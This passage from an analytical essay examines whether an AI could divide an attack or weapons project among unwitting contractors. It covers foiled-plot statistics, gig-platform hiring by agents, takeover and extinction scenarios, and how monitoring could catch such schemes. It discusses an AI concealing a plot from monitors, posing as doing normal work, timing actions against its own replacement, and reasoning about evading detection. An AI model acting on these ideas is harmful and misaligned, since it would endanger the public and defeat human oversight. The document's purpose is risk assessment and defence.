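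The agreement between the two studies is limited evidence because both rely on public sources and cover many of the same plots. Neither includes plots that nobody discovered or that intelligence agencies stopped in secret. Dahl also studied only failed plots, so he cannot tell how often police had informants close to attacks that succeeded. Only nine of his 176 plots ended because the plotters called them off, and 15 failed during the attempt. Many more may have ended unnoticed when someone could not get a part or lost interest, and Mueller's argument mainly predicts failures of this kind.

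The plots were also much smaller than a weapons programme. Only seven of the 86 involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about three-quarters were plans for bombings, shootings and similar attacks. Lone attackers carried out nearly 30% of their plots, compared with 16% for groups. Groups may fail more often because each extra participant might talk, but people working alone probably also choose simpler attacks.

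### If the helpers knew nothing

Most of the people who gave these plots away knew or suspected that they were dealing with terrorists, so an orchestrator who used only unwitting contractors would face far fewer leaks of this kind.

| First clue | Foiled plots | Would it remain if the helpers were unwitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Report or threat of a specific plot | 29 | Rarely, because almost nobody could describe the plot |
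| Links to known suspects or earlier terrorist acts | 17 | Only if the orchestrator was already under suspicion |
| An ordinary or preparatory crime | 12 | Yes, if the project still involved such crimes |
| Suspicious activity | 10 | Often, though some cases involved extremist talk or military training |

The last two rows account for about a third of the foiled plots. This is a crude guide to how many plots police would still have found, because they might have discovered some of the others another way, and unwitting helpers would also create new leads.

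The best example is from New Jersey, where a group of men asked a shop to copy a home video onto a DVD in January 2006. The shop assistant saw men in the video chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. Unsure what to do, he talked to his family that evening, then told his managers and called the police the next day. The FBI put two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before arresting six men over a plan to attack soldiers at the Fort Dix army base. The group had given the evidence to an unwitting contractor doing an ordinary job.

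Accidents can also expose a plot when everyone involved is loyal. In 1995, men in Manila who were planning to blow up about a dozen airliners over the Pacific started a fire that brought the Philippine authorities to their flat. Leaks from Aum Shinrikyo's facilities also drew complaints.

Unpaid bills can also cause trouble. A supplier who believes he has a normal customer will chase the debt and may sue, using the drawings as evidence, which a criminal accomplice can't easily do. An orchestrator could avoid this by paying promptly, but would still have to deal with wrong deliveries, insurance claims and contractors who wanted to discuss a design.

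Replacing accomplices with unwitting contractors may also mean using more people. Suppose each of ten accomplices has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, and each of 50 contractors has a 1% chance of reporting something odd. If they act independently, the chance that at least one person does so is about 40% in both cases. The percentages are invented, but they show that using unwitting helpers does not necessarily make a plot less likely to be discovered.

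However, an accomplice can tell the police who is planning what, which is the kind of information Dahl found most useful. A contractor can report only that a customer wanted a strange part or would not explain a delivery, and most such customers are innocent. Connecting weak clues might therefore matter more against this kind of project than it did in the plots Dahl studied.

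## What changes when an AI does the dividing?

An AI orchestrator would do a job that human organisers have done before, but it could handle far more of the planning itself and would need fewer people who knew the project's purpose. AI agents can already do parts of this job. They can work unaided for hours, as OpenAI's models did when they took over AISI's simulated company network, and they can advertise jobs and pay people through online platforms.

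### What agents have hired people to do

The documented jobs that AI agents have hired people to do are mostly harmless. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. RentAHuman's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, describes an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, meant partly to show how agents hire workers and spend money.

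The best evidence about the marketplace comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They collected the 303 job adverts publicly visible there on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after it opened. Ninety-nine came through software connections instead of the website. One account posted 20 adverts, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests a program was writing them. A person could have been directing the program, so nobody knows how many adverts came from agents acting on their own.

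The workers couldn't tell either. In the site's data, 300 of the 303 posters were labelled "human", including every one that used a software connection. One series of adverts was for workers to phone a public library and send what they learned to a web address, apparently for a program to read. These callers would have been close to unwitting contractors, though the purpose may have been innocent. Other adverts were plainly dishonest, such as one for someone to impersonate a job applicant in interviews. None of the six kinds of abuse in the study involved making a weapon.

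Advertising a job is also much easier than getting it done. The adverts offered 12,049 places, and the study's figures imply that the posters had filled only about 1% or 2% of them. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The site has grown since then, but its count of registered workers doesn't measure how much work agents give them.

An orchestrator would not need a special marketplace, because a machine shop that takes orders by email has no reason to ask whether a program wrote the message.

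Nobody has documented an AI using unwitting people to carry out a serious physical attack. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises a hypothetical case from Krook's paper, in which an agent divides a terrorist plot among five contractors who buy supplies, rent storage and visit a venue. Each job is legal, and none of the five knows the plan. The example stops before anyone assembles the supplies, which would be the hardest step to give to a stranger.

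Krook mainly asks who would be guilty. In the old case of the poisoned apple, the court could convict the husband who had planned the murder, but no court can convict an AI. Krook considers 20 combinations of people and scenarios and finds clear criminal liability in only one, where a user deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew or suspected, and in the remaining nine there is none. Police can still stop a plot when there is nobody to prosecute. The gap in the law does more damage before that point, because it gives users and platforms less reason to check what their agents are arranging.

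### The argument that an AI would find human hands

In *Transcript*, Yudkowsky responds to a Bankless podcast listener who objected that an AI could do nothing in the physical world without someone acting for it. He says the easy first step is "to get humans to do things", but he calls humans "glacially slow" and expects a superintelligent AI to use them only until it has built faster equipment of its own. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) similarly expect a very capable AI to rely on people or remote-controlled machines until robots are good enough.

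In this account, the contractors have to build only the first few machines, so the project could be much smaller than Lee's robot army. The AI would also have to invent machines that nobody has built yet.

Karnofsky's argument relies more on the number of AI copies than on invention. In Cold Takes, he supposes that training an AI as capable as a skilled remote worker takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money and get human allies to rent property, which would attract little attention because it would officially belong to those people. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly.

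Three hundred million AI planners would not increase the number of machinists. They could hire many machinists, who would still need materials, workshops and a believable explanation of the job.

### What RAND's team thought extinction would take

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

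| Route | What extinction would demand | The team's view |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Control of the world's 12,000 or so warheads | Some people would probably survive even if all of them exploded |
| Pandemic | Almost total lethality, rapid global spread and a way to reach isolated communities | Plausible, but immensely challenging |
| Climate change | A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases, made without the world's monitors intervening | Enough to leave nowhere habitable, but also immensely challenging |

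Vermeer adds four general requirements. The AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and conceal its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed.

These routes differ greatly in how well an AI could divide them. The nuclear route needs no new weapons, so the difficulty is taking control of existing ones. The climate route would leave perhaps the largest total trace of any project in this field. It would take 300 million tonnes of gas, more than 4,000 times the weight of all the chemical weapons that countries have declared and destroyed. Even if a thousand factories split the work, each would have to make 300,000 tonnes, and scientists could still measure the gas in the atmosphere. A pandemic would be the easiest to keep secret because it needs very little material.

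Extinction is also much harder to cause than mass harm. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. So the team's doubts about extinction are no reason to expect that an AI would fail to kill thousands or even millions of people.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control of the world could kill the remaining people whenever it liked. This is a fair answer to the point about isolated survivors, but it doesn't apply to an AI that is still hiring contractors in secret and whose whole plan could fail if somebody noticed.

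### Experiments, time and attention

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for the results of an experiment. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and an AI thinks *s* times as fast, the project becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast.

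The Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk took five years to begin production, including three years of experiments. If an AI had done everything else instantly, the experiments would still have taken three years.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. Old data may already contain the answer, a simulation may replace a test, or a designer may build something that works whichever theory is right. If an AI needed only a quarter of the experiments, the three years would become nine months. Their main example is Einstein's theory of gravity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 eclipse.

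That example is favourable because planets follow a few simple laws and astronomers had recorded Mercury's position with great care. But if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the success of biological work often depends on details of a particular laboratory that nobody wrote down, so an AI cannot extract them from the records.

Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) accepts that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make inventing a new weapon easy, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought a lot about how good AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how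 fast they think, and then estimating how long they would need to build it. Epoch AI knows of only one public estimate of this kind, about solar power. Publishing a detailed estimate for a weapon would be unwise, so the disagreement over how easily AI could invent one may be hard to settle in public.

The disagreement about timing is partly about whether the AI still needs people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR argues that AIs able to run their own factories, mines and robots are nearly imminent, while Lee thinks they may never come. Until such AIs exist, an AI that killed most people would also lose the workers who keep its computers running. An AI with its own goals would therefore have a reason to wait, but a human terrorist using an AI as a planner would not.

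An AI might also have too little time. If its developer was likely to replace it within a year, it could not follow a plan as slow as Operation Spiderweb, which took about a year and a half. To work faster, it would have to place larger orders closer together, and those are easier to notice.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would be watching the whole project. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable starts a plague and nobody suspects it. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that already knows what such systems can do, and suggests using cheap language models to check an AI's memory, messages and output for signs of a plot. Karnofsky thinks capable AIs might find security holes in a company's computers and make it look as if they were doing their normal work. The Sable story requires officials to be quite incompetent, but not obviously more so than the DTI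 was in 1988, when it had the warnings about the supergun and failed to connect them.

### What an AI would do better, and what would stay hard

Albright estimated that about 50 people were actively involved in the Khan network. An AI could handle most of their correspondence with workshops and hauliers, and keep hundreds of cover stories consistent. It could also do design work that would otherwise need a human expert, such as improving the poor drawings Tradefin received. Each expert it replaced would be one fewer person who could confess, defect or work for the CIA, as Tinner may have done.

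Inspection is harder to replace. An AI would know about a distant workshop only from instruments, photographs and what the workers told it. Workers who don't know what a part is for may not know which faults to mention. Neighbours of Aum's factory noticed a strange smell. A contractor who noticed a smell like that might not report it to an AI that had told him the liquid was harmless, or might report it to the fire brigade instead.

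An AI could also make many attempts, which weakens the argument that a long chain of steps makes success almost impossible. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 of them would give a 63% chance that at least one worked. But failures can expose the organiser. If the AI made its attempts one after another, and each also had a 20% chance of being traced and ending the campaign, the chance of success before exposure would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, even with unlimited attempts. Running the attempts at the same time would avoid some of this risk, but would require more money, contractors and materials at once. The attempts may also not be independent, because copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

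Having an AI do the planning does not reduce the amount of material a project needs. A thousand armed drones still need a thousand explosive charges, a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, and Tradefin's owner could not make rotors without the right steel. The need for hands-on skill is a less certain obstacle. The trial with 153 novices found that AI models from mid-2025 did not replace that skill, but today's models are much better.

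An AI orchestrator may leave better evidence than a human one. If it runs on a company's computers, its instructions, payments and messages pass through systems that can record them, whereas much of what Khan and Tahir agreed was presumably never written down. These records are useful only if someone checks them in time. An AI running on private or stolen computers would leave no such records with its developer, though the contractors would still have its messages.

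### When the contractors are also AIs

An AI orchestrator could give the desk work to other AI agents. Humans have already done something similar. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on computer networks. According to Help Net Security, the attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and presented the attack as a series of innocuous tasks. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Unlike work spread across separate contractors, all of the agent's work went through one supplier, Anthropic, which could examine the whole pattern.

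Agents might also overlook harm that they had enough information to notice. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a software project among eight programmers. One project was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the result showed which goal the agents favoured.

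Teams of agents generally favoured safety less than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. For two weaker models, the gap was one to five points. But the gap did not consistently grow with capability. In a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

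Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own part and left the safety of the whole to others. Teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer problems, and they were less likely to fix those they found. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to about four points after the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, finding and fixing problems. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

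Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a shared safety document. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious requests such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's.

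Unlike unwitting contractors, these agents knew the goals of the whole project. None of them was helping to build a weapon, and all the models came from one company. The results still suggest that an AI contractor that sees a worrying clue may treat it as somebody else's problem, much as the DTI's officials did. Appointing a safety lead would be little use against a malicious orchestrator, who would not appoint one. A developer or platform would have to provide equivalent oversight from outside, for example by letting one monitor see the work of every agent on an account.

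### AI that helps defenders combine records

AI may help defenders most with the dull work of reading files. In the hypothetical trade described earlier, one person would need about 55 years to examine 100,000 unusual orders. Software could read them all quickly and look for orders that belong together, which four separate shop owners could not do.

Linking orders correctly is difficult because 400,000 unusual orders form about 80 billion possible pairs. If one project had placed four of the orders, only six of those pairs would be genuine links. A program that wrongly linked one pair in a million would produce 80,000 false links, and even one that erred once in a billion would produce 80. Requiring all four orders to match would remove most of the false links, unless the orders matched for an innocent reason, such as a shared wholesaler.

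A marketplace that sees its own adverts has a much easier task. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and tried them on the 303 adverts. The rules flagged 52, of which 51 were abusive. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had already read the adverts when they wrote the rules, and about one advert in six was abusive. The rules wrongly flagged one of the 252 adverts that weren't abusive, a rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, a million orders that included ten for weapons would produce about 4,000 false alarms. Even if the rules caught all ten, only about one flagged order in 400 would be for a weapon.

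AI can make the next round of checks much less work for the investigator, but a customer may still lose a bank account or have to explain an order to the police. Easier checks may also tempt agencies to flag far more people.

How much privacy people lose depends on which records defenders combine. Combining everyone's purchases, travel and messages to find a few plots would expose millions of innocent people, and whoever held the collection could use it for other purposes. Conversations with chatbots are especially sensitive. NextDraft's *Criminal Enterprise System* quotes a Bloomberg article that describes chatbots as a new source of criminal evidence and as substitutes for therapists and lawyers. The law usually protects people's conversations with those professionals.

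Monitoring agents that spend money and hire people would be less intrusive than monitoring everyone who talks to a chatbot. The agents' logs would still contain some private information about their users, but far fewer people would be affected, and a company could look at an agent's whole project without guessing which orders belonged together. This would work only for agents whose computers the company controls. For other agents, defenders would still depend on suppliers, banks and neighbours, who see only parts of the project.
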